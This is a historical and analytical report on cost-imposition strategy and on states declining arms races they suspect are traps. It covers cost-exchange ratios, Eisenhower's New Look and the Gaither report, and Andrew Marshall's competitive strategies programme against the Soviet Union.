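# Refusing to race: when states suspect that a rival's technology programme is meant to exhaust them

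## What it means to bait a rival into a ruinous race

Cost imposition is a peacetime strategy in which a state tries to make a rival spend more, relative to its means, on responding to a move than the state spent on making it. The move is usually military, such as a new bomber, missile shield or class of warship. American planners developed the idea during the Cold War and still use it. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems*, a US Air Force list of research questions with answers from 2026, includes a proposal to buy many cheap satellites instead of a few very expensive ones. The aim is to make an enemy spend more on jamming or destroying the network than it could hope to gain.

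States targeted by this strategy know about it too. President Eisenhower feared in the 1950s that Moscow wanted the United States to spend itself into ruin. Some Soviet officials later suspected the same of Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, and Chinese writers have since suspected it of several American programmes. The obvious response to such a suspicion is to decline the race, but it is much harder to establish that any government declined for that reason, because states that spend little on a race often have other reasons to do so.

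Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, counts any greater hardship for the rival, fiscal or otherwise, as cost imposition, while *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions* (2024) applies the term only when the first mover intends the rival's extra spending. To keep the intention distinct, this report uses "baiting" to mean running or advertising a programme chiefly so that the rival will overspend on a reply.

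An auction shows how baiting works. Two dealers with 100 pounds each want the same painting, but a clock is sold first. The first dealer doesn't want the clock but bids 59 for it. The second bids 60, wins, and has 40 left, so the first buys the painting for 41. The first dealer's bid was a risk, though. If the second had stopped at 59, the first would have been left with an unwanted clock and 41 pounds, and the second would have bought the painting for 42.

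The second dealer's options have names in military competition. Outbidding the rival for the clock is matching, which means answering a programme by building the same kind of thing. If the dealer really needs a clock, buying a similar one from a shop for 20 pounds is an asymmetric response, a different and cheaper move that cancels the effect of the rival's. Staying silent is a refusal to race, which means choosing to spend less than one could in the field the rival has picked.

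### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

Suppose state A spends 10 on a programme and state B spends 30 on a reply. The cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of the reply divided by the cost of the original move, is 3. That seems to favour A, but the result depends on the size of the two economies. If A's yearly output is 1,000, its programme takes 1 percent of that. B's burden can't be calculated without knowing B's output.

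| B's yearly output | A's cost as a share of output | B's cost as a share of output | Heavier burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1% | 12% | B, twelve times over |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3% | B, three times over |
| 3,000 | 1% | 1% | Equal |
| 6,000 | 1% | 0.5% | A, twice over |

A comes out ahead only when the cost-exchange ratio exceeds the ratio of B's economy to A's. If B's economy is six times the size of A's, A could make B spend three dollars for every dollar of its own and still exhaust itself first.

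The war in Ukraine shows how much the two measures can differ. Ukraine's military spending is less than half of Russia's, yet Just Security puts it at an estimated 40 percent of Ukrainian output, against 7.5 percent for Russia. The comparison also depends on which spending is counted. In 2012, by Ekman's figures, the United States spent $646 billion on defence, or 4.2 percent of its output, and China about $180 billion, or roughly 2 percent. But by one estimate, only $226 billion of the American total, or 1.5 percent of output, went to forces that might fight China. Counted that way, the American burden was lighter than China's rather than twice as heavy.

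Measuring each side's spending as a share of its output still does not show who gained. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), where he treated a cost as shorthand for whatever else the money would have done. A is safer if B's 30 comes out of its attack forces, but A's military position is unchanged if the money comes out of B's hospitals.

Schelling illustrates the point with numbers. A state wants fifty missiles to survive an enemy attack, so it plans to buy a hundred at $1 each, half of which would survive. Its enemy then invents a device that would destroy three-quarters of them. Fully protected missiles cost $2.20 each, so the state buys fifty of those for $110. It spends only $10 more than planned, but it has half as many missiles with which to strike first, and the enemy is delighted. If the state can also buy flimsy missiles at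 53 cents each, a quarter of which would survive, it buys two hundred of those instead, because they provide the same fifty survivors for $106. The enemy has again raised the state's costs only slightly, but it now faces twice as many missiles as it did before it invented the device.

A high ratio can also make a sensible reply look foolish. People asked Schelling whether he would pay $100 for a vest to stop a five-cent bullet. He would if he valued his life; the price gap matters to the person deciding whether to buy the bullet. News reports make the same mistake when they compare the price of the $2 million missiles the US Navy has fired in the Red Sea with that of the $2,000 Houthi drones they were fired at. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* calls that comparison misleading, and Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* compares the interceptor's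 cost with the loss it prevents, which may be a $2.5 billion destroyer.

That is right for a single shot but less reassuring over a long campaign. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, at up to $50,000 each. Firing a $4 million interceptor at each one would have cost $216 billion, which is comparable to Ukraine's annual output. Ukraine instead developed its own way to counter the drones.

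### Four readings of one programme

A government can see that a rival has started an expensive programme, but it has to guess why. The Chinese debate over the Third Offset Strategy, an American plan of 2014 to regain a military lead through new technology, shows the range of guesses. In *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, Fan (2017) sorted hundreds of Chinese papers on the plan into three camps. The first saw it as a trap to drag China and Russia into a competition that favoured the United States, the second as a hoax to cover American weakness, and the third as a real attempt to strengthen American superiority. Fan, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, leaned towards the third view. He added that the plan might help the American military obtain a larger research budget, which makes domestic politics and profit a fourth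 possible motive.

The best response depends on how a government reads the rival's programme. If the threat is real, the government needs a reply that works, whether a matching programme or a cheaper counter, even if the cost-exchange ratio is poor. A government that holds a trap belief, meaning it believes the programme is bait, has reason to make the smallest reply that keeps the country safe. One that holds a hoax belief, meaning it believes the programme will not work, whatever its purpose, will watch the tests, pay for some research as insurance and otherwise wait. If contractors and legislators are keeping the programme alive, patience may be best, since a loud response gives them their argument for the next budget.

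A state can waste money by treating bait as a threat, but if it dismisses a real threat as bait, it may discover the mistake in a war. For this reason, Ekman warns that "acquiescence", or leaving a rival's strength uncontested, is risky.

The readings can all be true at once. A weapon can work, provoke a ruinous response and enrich its makers, and officials may support it for different reasons. Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, describes a Pentagon argument over two fighter programmes, one of which was plainly better value. A colleague defended the weaker one by saying it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman did not understand the claim, had no reply, and gave way. The phrase served to protect the programme's budget, but a foreign analyst who later found it in the files could easily have taken it for the programme's purpose.

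States also deceive for mixed reasons. In 1983 the US Army tried to rig the first two of four tests of a missile interceptor to deceive the Soviet Union. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the plan did not affect the outcome of those two tests. It found no evidence that the Defense Department had misled Congress about the successful fourth test. A Soviet analyst would have had some basis for suspecting trickery. But the Army's stated aim was to influence arms control talks, so an analyst who inferred a plot against the Soviet budget would have gone too far.

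### Intent and effect

A programme can drain a rival even if nobody intended it to, or if the programme hardly exists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* describes how fear of a German atomic bomb drove many of the scientists who pressed for the American one. Hitler had decided against a sprint for the bomb in June 1942, but the American project went on to take 0.4 percent of national output in 1944, a cost Germany had imposed by accident. The same article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a state could impose such costs deliberately with AI, where advances are fairly easy to fake and others might spend heavily to copy an ability that nobody has.

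Historians can also read an intention into events afterwards. Some credit Britain with a cost-imposing victory over Germany before 1914, because the battleship *Dreadnought* made every older fleet obsolete, including Germany's. Ekman doubts this, and the figures support him. Britain had the largest fleet, so it had the most to lose from making older ships obsolete. Its own reforms retired 150 ships, and the new ones cost as much as 30 percent more than the previous class. At least one assessment found that the two countries had put equivalent resources into the contest.

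Bait fails if the rival does not respond to it. Schelling saw that the response must be cheap enough to tempt the rival but expensive enough to hurt it. If it costs too much for what it achieves, the rival does without, and "we get nothing for our trouble." Ekman adds that the rival must see itself as competing in that field. As of 2014, China had made no major investment in hunting American submarines, despite the large American advantage under water.

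Whether such a non-response counts as failure depends on what the first state wanted. Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, writes that cost-imposing strategies can be used to channel a competitor into wasteful activity or to persuade it that some activity is too costly to attempt. Staying out of the race defeats the first aim but fulfils the second, so a government that believes it has avoided a trap may have done what its opponent hoped.

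Baiting a rival may also lead it to build something dangerous, not just to waste money. In the early 1970s a Soviet general working for American intelligence passed Moscow false reports that the United States had secretly kept a biological weapons programme after renouncing such weapons. In January 1973, at about the time the reports arrived, the Soviet leadership stepped up its own programme. The timing does not prove that the reports were the cause. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the Americans had been a little too clever.

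### Telling belief from other causes of restraint

To show that a state limited its spending because its leaders thought a rival's programme was a trap, one needs evidence that the leaders believed this, that they spent less than they could have, and that nothing else explains the lower spending equally well.

Public statements are the easiest evidence of a state's beliefs to find, but also the weakest. A rich state that suspects a trap will announce that it will not be drawn in. A state that cannot keep up will announce the same thing, because it would rather seem prudent than poor, and so may a state that is racing in secret. The announcement therefore does little to show which kind of state made it. The wish to be noticed can also distort published commentary. SOAS's *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals About China's Foreign Policy* (2026) describes Chinese analysts competing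 for attention after Washington issued that document. One way to stand out was to call it a deliberate trap, when Western commentators saw an American retreat.

Private records made before the budget decision are stronger evidence. Katagiri and Min studied over 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and found that private messages gave the White House a more precise measure of Moscow's resolve than public ones did, and that actions were more informative than either. Suspicion of a trap may leave fainter traces than resolve does, but the reason for preferring private statements still applies. Private papers can still mislead, because an official who wants to kill a programme at home has good reason to write that the rival's version is bait. Even full archives do not guarantee agreement. Darnton (2018) notes in *Archives and Inference* that scholars reach opposite conclusions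 about whether Franklin Roosevelt sought or avoided conflict before Pearl Harbor.

A state can refuse a race only if it could have spent more, so identifying a refusal requires an estimate of what the state could have afforded. Estimates usually start by comparing its defence burden, or military spending as a share of national output, with its own past burden and with those of similar states. The comparison must also cover spending in the field in question, because a government can refuse a race in space weapons while its total military budget rises.

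The hardest part of showing that a state held back because it suspected a trap is ruling out other explanations. The state may have been too poor. Its engineers may have doubted that the technology would work, in which case the state held back because it suspected a hoax, not a trap. Foreign suppliers may have cut off the parts, or leaders may have wanted the money for something else. The best evidence comes from cases where one of these conditions changes but the belief in a trap does not. If spending jumps as soon as the parts arrive, while officials still talk of a trap, then the shortage was holding it down. If a government grows richer, sees the technology proved and still holds back, the case that the belief explains its restraint is much stronger.

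Fan's account shows how hard it can be to tell why a state declines to race. He expected China to avoid a tit-for-tat technology race and thought America's rivals might try to stay out of a "competition trap". He put Chinese defence spending at 1.25 to 1.5 percent of output, so there was room to spend more. But he also wrote that China's priorities were prosperity by 2021 and a modern socialist country by 2049. A government with those priorities might have held back even if it had never suspected a trap.

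## Eisenhower's fear that Moscow wanted America to spend itself into ruin, 1953–1961

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States was fighting in Korea and running a large deficit, and the Truman administration had left plans for even larger forces. Eisenhower wanted to spend less on defence, and one reason he gave was that Soviet leaders wanted Americans to spend more.

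In his *Radio Address to the American People on the National Security and Its Costs* (19 May 1953), Eisenhower said Soviet leaders hoped that their military threat would force on America "an unbearable security burden leading to economic disaster." He argued that the country therefore needed a defence it could afford indefinitely, not "sudden, blind responses to a series of fire-alarm emergencies."

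Eisenhower held a broad trap belief: he suspected that the Soviet military threat as a whole was bait, rather than any particular bomber or missile. His vice president went further in a radio address of March 1954, reprinted as *Richard Nixon on US military strategy* (1954). Nixon said the Kremlin planned to draw the United States into little wars all over the world and to keep it "armed to the teeth" until it went bankrupt. He said the administration had decided not to "fall into these traps" and so had adopted a new military policy. If Nixon's account is right, the belief led directly to the administration's restraint.

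### The New Look

Truman's last budget provided for $78.6 billion of federal spending in the year from July 1953, with a deficit of $9.9 billion. Eisenhower cut the request for new money by about $8.5 billion. When he presented the plan to leading members of Congress on 30 April, Senator Robert Taft, a fellow Republican, was appalled at how small the cuts were. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Taft thought the new administration would spend as much as Truman and lose the next congressional election.

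The policy Nixon referred to became known as the New Look. Its main text is NSC 162/2, a secret paper adopted in October 1953 by the National Security Council (1953), the president's committee of senior officials on foreign and military policy. The Council wanted to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. It reasoned that excessive government spending would lead to inflationary deficits or repressive taxes. Inflation would discourage saving and bring economic controls, while high taxes would weaken the incentive to invest. Both would slow the growth needed to pay for future defence. The Council admitted that nobody could say in advance how much spending would do serious damage, but it judged the danger already substantial.

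Eisenhower relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation rather than matching the Soviet army division for division, because nuclear weapons offered far more destruction for the money. In May 1953 he said that three aircraft with modern weapons could nearly equal the destructive power of the 2,700 planes that had supported the breakout from Normandy in 1944. He planned to put almost 60 cents of every defence dollar into air power and air defence. In a war, the United States would treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and allies would supply most of the ground troops for local conflicts.

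Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the idea to the public in January 1954, in the speech reprinted as *John Foster Dulles on "massive retaliatory power"* (1954). He said that householders lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every home, because they rely on a community that can punish burglars. He wanted the free world to protect itself the same way, with "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost."

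The National Security Council had foreseen a weakness in the policy. As the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, the American threat might do less to deter local attacks around the edges of the Soviet bloc, because an enemy might doubt that Washington would risk its own cities over a minor war.

Federal budget tables, Pentagon personnel counts and the stockpile totals that Washington later declassified show how American forces changed under the policy.

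| | 1953 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending | $53 billion | $48 billion |
| Defence burden (share of national output) | about 14% | about 9% |
| Soldiers in the US Army | 1.5 million | 0.9 million |
| Nuclear warheads | about 1,200 | about 18,600 |

Eisenhower's budgetary restraint explains only part of the fall in the defence burden. The Korean armistice of July 1953 would have lowered spending under almost any president. The economy also grew, so the $53 billion spent in 1953 would have been only about 10 percent of output in 1960. But prices rose over the same years, so the real cut in spending was deeper than the $5 billion in the table.

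Eisenhower refused to race in conventional arms but raced hard in nuclear ones. The Army lost two-fifths of its soldiers while the nuclear stockpile, shown in the last row of the table, grew about sixteenfold.

### The pressure to race after Sputnik

In April 1957 the National Security Council authorised several studies of how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. A panel under H. Rowan Gaither, the chairman of the Ford Foundation, carried out one of them. Before the panel had finished, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. The rocket was a version of a Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The panel presented its findings, usually called the Gaither report, on 7 November.

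The Security Resources Panel (1957), as it was officially called, had gone well beyond its original question. It warned that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, when Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground. Its most urgent proposals were to get bombers into the air faster, disperse them to more bases and build missiles sooner. It wanted the first American ICBM force to have 600 missiles instead of 80, "to match Russia's expected early ICBM capability." It also proposed fallout shelters for civilians across the country.

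The programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, at a time when annual military spending was about $40 billion. Shelters accounted for $22.5 billion of the total. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, argued in the National Security Council that they would add to deterrence, because an enemy who knew that Americans could survive an attack would also know that they were ready to retaliate.

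Budget officials calculated that the government could pay for the panel's most urgent measures and still have a surplus over five years. Adding the shelters would turn that surplus into a $19 billion deficit, and adding the items the panel had listed as contingencies would raise the deficit to $36 billion.

Eisenhower's decisions roughly followed that division. In January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion more for the current year, mostly for missiles, bomber bases and warning radar. He did not adopt the target of 600 early ICBMs, and he never built the national shelter system. According to the Office of the Historian, the Council decision he approved on shelters and several other proposals called for further reports during 1958.

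The argument over a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs, lasted for the rest of Eisenhower's presidency. In 1958, American intelligence analysts thought Moscow could have 500 of the missiles by the early 1960s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser to the government, who wrote that the official 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The declassified text of the September 1961 estimate instead gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but by either count the United States was well ahead.

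If Eisenhower had accepted the panel's target, he would have built hundreds of missiles to match a force that did not yet exist. His caution looks wise for that reason, but it does not show that he had avoided a Soviet attempt to make America overspend. The larger estimates came from American analysts, and the Army and Navy disputed them at the time.

### Did Moscow have such a plan?

Eisenhower and his colleagues offered little evidence that Moscow wanted America to spend itself into ruin. In his radio address, Eisenhower said Soviet leaders had plainly declared that free people could not pay for enormous armed forces and keep their way of life. Such a declaration would show that Soviet leaders expected heavy military spending to harm America, but not that they planned to provoke it.

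Dulles tried to set out the Soviet plan. He said the Soviet communists sought to overextend the free nations in efforts which, "as Lenin put it", were beyond their strength, "so that they come to practical bankruptcy". Then, in Lenin's words, "our victory is assured."

The phrases match a passage in *"Left-Wing" Communism*, Lenin's 1920 pamphlet on revolutionary tactics, but Dulles's version joined two separate conditions and turned them into a remark about national budgets. Lenin was listing the conditions for a workers' revolution. One was that hostile classes should have weakened themselves by fighting each other in a struggle beyond their strength. Another was that wavering middle-class democrats should have disgraced themselves through their "practical bankruptcy", by which he meant political failure. The passage has nothing to do with military spending, and it cannot support the claim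 that Moscow planned to bankrupt the United States.

Eisenhower had recently described the arms build-up in a way that is hard to reconcile with the idea that Moscow had planned it. On 16 April 1953, a month before his radio address, he told newspaper editors that the result of Soviet policy had been "ironic" for the Soviet Union, since its growing power had alarmed the free nations into arming themselves. That result would not have been ironic if Soviet leaders had wanted America to arm.

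The theory was also hard to disprove, because its believers could treat both Soviet threats and Soviet friendliness as economic warfare. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors began making friendlier gestures. That April a New Zealand newspaper, the Press, carried a report from Washington, *U.S. Considers Effects Of Defence Spending Cuts* (1953), on how experts there interpreted the change. They thought the Russians had spent seven years trying to scare America into inflation and were now trying to "smile us into disarmament, deflation, unemployment and depression."

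The plan would also have been a poor one. In 1957 the Security Resources Panel estimated that Soviet output was a little over a third of America's, and that Soviet military spending was roughly $40 billion a year, about the same as the American figure. To exhaust the richer country first, Moscow needed to draw out nearly three dollars of American spending for each dollar of its own, but it was getting only about one. Soviet leaders could still have hoped to bankrupt America, especially if they thought capitalist economies were fragile, but they were straining their own economy much harder.

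Later Soviet conduct fits other motives better than a plan to bankrupt America. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country after Stalin, announced in January 1960 that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men and rely more on missiles. Like Eisenhower, he wanted cheaper defence. He also boasted about missiles he did not have, which helped frighten Americans into building more of their own. He probably wanted the West to respect Soviet strength rather than to spend more on weapons, since a larger American arsenal left him further behind.

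### What held Eisenhower back

The National Security Council's private minutes also record this fear, which matters because public speeches are weak evidence of what a government believes. On 7 October 1953, the budget director, Joseph Dodge, told his colleagues that "all of us know" it was a Soviet objective to destroy the capitalist economy through economic warfare. Eisenhower agreed that it would be unrealistic to ignore the economic threat. He seems to have taken the idea seriously in private, though Dodge, who pressed it, was the official with most reason to want a smaller budget.

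Eisenhower's own arguments at that meeting applied to any long and expensive military effort, whether or not the Soviets wanted to provoke it. He said Americans would accept heavy sacrifices for a year or two, perhaps three, but not indefinitely. After that, the government would have to impose compulsory controls. The country could "lick the whole world" if it was willing to adopt Hitler's system, he argued, but it would then have lost the way of life it was defending.

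Three weeks later the Council adopted NSC 162/2, which attributed the economic danger to American spending, taxing and borrowing. The paper described Soviet efforts to divide the Western allies, subvert governments and exploit the fear of atomic war, but did not mention any effort to make the United States overspend.

Dulles's statements illustrate how the public case differed from the private debate. At the October meeting he argued, "with obvious emotion" according to the minutes, that the need to balance the budget did not justify throwing out the common defence. Three months later he warned the public about Lenin and bankruptcy. He may have changed his mind, or citing a Soviet plan may simply have been a good way to present a compromise. A president who cuts defence during a cold war can be accused of weakness, but if the enemy wants high spending, he can present the cuts as resistance.

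The order of events also counts against Nixon's account, in which the administration discovered the Kremlin's plan and then designed a policy to defeat it. Dulles had already set out the main idea before the 1952 election. In *New Policy of Boldness*, he rejected matching the Soviet armies "man for man", which would mean "bankruptcy everywhere", and called for a force that could retaliate. During the campaign Eisenhower complained, as Time reported in *National Affairs*, that under Truman's policy the taxpayer was "dancing to the Soviet tune". He was objecting to the effect of Soviet pressure on American taxes, which he could do without believing that Moscow intended it.

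Eisenhower's resistance to higher spending after Sputnik is the best evidence that he was motivated by more than convenience. Public fear had risen sharply, and the country could have afforded a larger programme. He still refused to treat the emergency as a reason to spend whatever his advisers asked, just as he had promised in 1953. But high-altitude U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and according to *This Day In History* their pictures persuaded him that the threat was smaller than the Gaither panel feared. He would therefore have had reason not to race even if he had never suspected a trap.

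Eisenhower's fiscal conservatism explains more of the record than his belief that Moscow wanted America to spend itself into ruin. It predated the accusation against Moscow, shaped the reasoning in NSC 162/2, and fits his choice to fund the cheaper half of the Gaither programme. In early 1960, Time's *The Presidency* reported that one of his critics, the columnist Joseph Alsop, called his concern for fiscal responsibility an "obsession".

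Despite this fear, Eisenhower sometimes opposed cuts. When members of Congress wanted to reduce his budget in May 1957, he went on television to call defence cuts "a fearful gamble", as the Associated Press reported in *Eisenhower Labels Budget Cuts 'Fearful Gamble' in TV Speech*. He wanted a level of spending that the country could sustain for decades. His suspicion of Moscow probably strengthened that preference and certainly helped him defend it, but he had enough other reasons to hold it.

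## The American competitive strategies programme, 1972–1989

Eisenhower had suspected Moscow of provoking America into ruinous spending. In 1972 the American analyst Andrew Marshall proposed that Washington try to shape Soviet spending, though he cared more about what Moscow bought than how much it spent. His approach became known as competitive strategies, a planning method that set lasting American strengths against lasting Soviet weaknesses.

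Marshall joined RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, in 1949. In October 1973 he took charge of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which he ran for more than forty years. According to *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), he had formed most of his ideas before he joined the office. Net assessment means comparing two rivals as they would really compete or fight, so it covers training, plans and decision-making habits as well as numbers of weapons.

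### Marshall's method

Marshall set out his argument in a secret RAND paper of April 1972, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. The German translation, RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), opens with the basic idea that the United States was in a long arms race, so it should work out what kind of contest this was, settle its own aims and become a strong competitor.

Marshall borrowed from the study of business. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a review for the Pentagon, traces his paper to his interest in how large organisations behave and in the strategy courses at Harvard Business School. The business analogy caught on at RAND, where Shishko compared the Pentagon to a firm deciding what to produce and how much of it in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (1979). Marshall thought the Pentagon should ask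 what strategy would give it an advantage in a given field before choosing a weapon. Both sides had limited resources, so America needed to spend less to reach its goals than the Soviets spent to reach theirs.

The work began with a study of the rival's habits. Marshall saw the Soviet government as a collection of organisations with their own budgets, traditions and fears, rather than as one person weighing costs and benefits. These organisations might go on buying things that made little sense for the country as a whole. Andrew May, a later associate director of Marshall's office, told Manea (2014), in *The Art of Tailoring Competitive Strategies*, that analysts should look for spending that seems odd and ask what in the rival's history or leadership explains it. Some Americans resisted this approach at first because they assumed that a centralised dictatorship would notice wasteful spending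 and correct it at once.

Analysts then had to judge whether the weakness would last. A new bomber takes a decade or more to develop, so designing one to exploit a weakness that the rival can fix in two years is pointless. The Pentagon's planners in the 1980s looked fifteen to twenty years ahead.

Next, the planners chose a move likely to draw a Soviet reply that suited the United States. Andre describes a guideline that the reply should fit the rival's existing values and interests, because people are easier to predict when they do what they already want to do. Finally, the planners watched what the Soviets did and adjusted. They worked through at least three moves on paper: an American action, a Soviet response and an American counter-response. Marshall expected many of these forecasts to be wrong, so he wanted several options in reserve.

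The planners aimed to raise Soviet costs, but they also hoped to draw Soviet money into less threatening forces, or to encourage Moscow to keep forces that America could easily defeat. By Schelling's reasoning, Washington gained if Moscow moved money from missiles to air defence, even if total Soviet spending stayed the same.

Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, told Congress in January 1989 that the programme's objective was "not to bankrupt the Soviet Union or undermine its economy." But Andre records that secret Pentagon guidance from the start of the decade had stressed imposing costs on the Soviets. A Soviet official who suspected the United States of trying to impose such costs would have been right about one strand of American planning, but wrong to suspect a plan for economic ruin.

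### Bombers against a long border

Marshall's standard example was the American bomber force. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* (1989), he argues that three decades of new American bombers and cruise missiles had pushed Moscow into buying anti-aircraft missiles and other purely defensive weapons. These were expensive and threatened America less than tanks or ballistic missiles would have.

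Geography made air defence expensive for the Soviet Union. Bombers could cross the border at any point, so the defender had to watch all of it, and American analysts put its length at about 12,000 miles, or 19,000 kilometres. The curve of the earth hides an aircraft flying at an altitude of 100 metres from a ground radar until it is about 50 kilometres away, so each radar can watch a stretch of border about 100 kilometres wide for aircraft at that height. A single line of radars around the whole border would need about 190 stations, even with no overlap between them and no further radars behind the line.

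Stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect, seemed likely to make much of this equipment obsolete. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* explained in 1987 that the Pentagon wanted to use obsolescence to offset Moscow's lead in military investment. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger also expected the less stealthy B-1B bomber and a new cruise missile to keep the conventional bomber force effective well into the 1990s, the magazine reported. Moscow would therefore have to maintain its old air defences while it paid for new ones.

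Ekman lists Soviet purchases of more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least fifteen major types of aircraft. Andrew Krepinevich and two colleagues at CSBA, a Washington defence research centre, concluded in 2012 that the B-1 had imposed disproportionate costs on the Soviet Union and drawn money away from its offensive weapons.

To check that claim, Ekman compared Weinberger's estimate of Soviet spending with his own estimate of what America had paid for its bombers and the tanker aircraft that refuel them. Such histories usually leave out the American costs.

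| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure covers | Purchase of bombers and tankers | Surface-to-air missiles only |
| Cost | $128 billion | $120 billion |
| What it leaves out | Upgrades, crews, bases and operations | Radars, guns and fighter aircraft |

On these figures, the United States paid $128 billion and the Soviet Union $120 billion, a cost-exchange ratio of about 0.94. But the Soviet economy was much smaller. If it was half the size of the American one, a common estimate at the time, the burden on it was nearly twice as heavy. The United States would lose that advantage only if its full costs were more than twice the Soviet ones.

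Nobody can say with confidence whether they did. Running a bomber fleet for decades can cost more than buying it, but so can running thousands of missile sites. The two figures also cover different periods. Ekman's includes the B-2 stealth bomber, which entered service in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, while Weinberger published his in January 1987. It is also unclear what the $120 billion measures. American analysts often priced Soviet weapons at what they would have cost to build in America, which can badly misstate what Moscow gave up. Ekman called the bomber contest a "qualified success", pending better evidence.

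### Would Moscow have spent the money anyway?

Soviet leaders had their own reasons to spend heavily on air defence. On the first day of the German invasion in June 1941, the Luftwaffe destroyed more than a thousand Soviet aircraft, most of them on the ground. After the war the Soviet Union made air defence a separate service, whose commanders had good reason to ask for more radars and missiles whatever America did. Ekman accepts that the power of this service might explain the spending without any American strategy.

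The dates give this objection some support. Stalin ordered a ring of anti-aircraft missiles around Moscow in 1950, two years before the first flight of the B-52, which became the core of the American bomber fleet. But the threat was already real, since the United States had atomic bombs and aircraft to drop them from.

Later events suggest that the Soviet Union built air defences out of habit as well as in response to a threat. By the mid-1970s the United States had closed nearly all the anti-aircraft missile sites around its cities because they were useless against Soviet ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union faced American ballistic missiles too, but kept building air defences. The comparison is imperfect, since the Soviet bomber force was much smaller than the American one, but it suggests that the two governments would have responded differently to the same threat.

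A second objection is that the strategy came after the decisions it is supposed to explain. Ekman notes that in January 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, cited the cost to the Soviets as part of his case for buying bombers. By then the factories had finished building the B-47, the B-52 and the main tanker aircraft, all of which count towards Ekman's $128 billion. The Air Force had bought them to carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. Politics also influenced the B-1 programme, which President Carter cancelled in 1977 and President Reagan revived in 1981 after attacking the cancellation in his election campaign.

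In a 1988 paper that Andre quotes, Marshall said several earlier officials had tried to shape Soviet spending, but "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis". The payoff had seemed almost self-evident to them. McNamara's argument shows that the idea existed before Marshall gave it a method, but not that it decided how many bombers America bought.

Marshall's defenders have a good reply to the first objection. May told Manea that the best opportunities come from what a rival is already doing or fears, and that the strategist's job is to amplify it. On this view, the Soviet obsession with air defence explains why the strategy could work, rather than refuting it. Balzer (2024) describes how Marshall and a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, studied Soviet military spending and concluded that the German invasion had left Moscow predisposed to invest in air defence.

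The reply saves the method but reduces what it can be said to have achieved. If the Soviets were going to spend heavily in any case, America can take credit only for the extra. If Moscow would have spent $90 billion of its $120 billion without any new American bombers, the bombers drew out only $30 billion. The same correction applies to the American side, because the Air Force would have bought many of the aircraft simply to deter a war. If it would have bought $110 billion worth anyway, the United States spent an extra $18 billion to draw out $30 billion, a better bargain than the totals suggest. Other guesses would produce a loss. To settle the matter, historians would need Soviet records showing which air defence projects began in response to particular American aircraft. Ekman quotes a 2012 assessment that nobody had yet studied the contest in detail using Russian sources.

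### The Competitive Strategies Council

In February 1986 Weinberger announced that competitive strategies would be a major theme at the Pentagon for the rest of Reagan's presidency. He had taken the idea largely from his adviser Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had worked with Marshall at RAND. Weinberger wanted to make such thinking routine rather than occasional. The armed services were less keen. When his office asked for examples of programmes that supported the initiative, one service replied that its entire current budget plan was "a competitive strategy".

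The Competitive Strategies Council, which Weinberger chaired, first met on 21 May 1987. Its members included the heads of the armed services and the directors of two intelligence agencies. In July it set up a fifteen-person task force to look for Soviet weaknesses in a conventional war in Europe. The task force started with more than 100 possible vulnerabilities and ended with four proposals: that NATO attack Soviet airfields with unmanned weapons, strike tanks far behind the front, disrupt the Soviet chain of command, and prepare offensives in other regions. The last was meant to exploit Soviet commanders' dread of a long war on several fronts.

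These proposals relied on missiles, sensors and drones, and included little about crewed aircraft and other large systems, the services' traditional priorities. When Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, asked in February 1988 for budgets that left room for the task force's ideas, the services had reason to worry about their own programmes.

They also had serious arguments. Early estimates put the cost of the new weapons at between $15 billion and $60 billion over six years, but according to the Heritage Foundation, the Pentagon later raised this to between $20 billion and $25 billion a year. The Soviets could confuse the sensors on some of the weapons with smoke and decoys, or park their tanks next to buildings. The American programme was designed to exploit Soviet weaknesses, but it might have cost far more than the Soviet countermeasures.

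The initiative did not last long enough for anyone to find out. The Council held its sixth and last meeting in September 1988. Two months later, Carlucci's deputy signed a memorandum that Andre judged to have "effectively derailed" the programme, and people close to the programme believed that the services and the Joint Staff had arranged this. By 1990 the Competitive Strategies Office consisted of one military officer. Andre found that the Council had never recommended a decision directly related to the long-term competition with the Soviet Union, and that the secretary had never made one.

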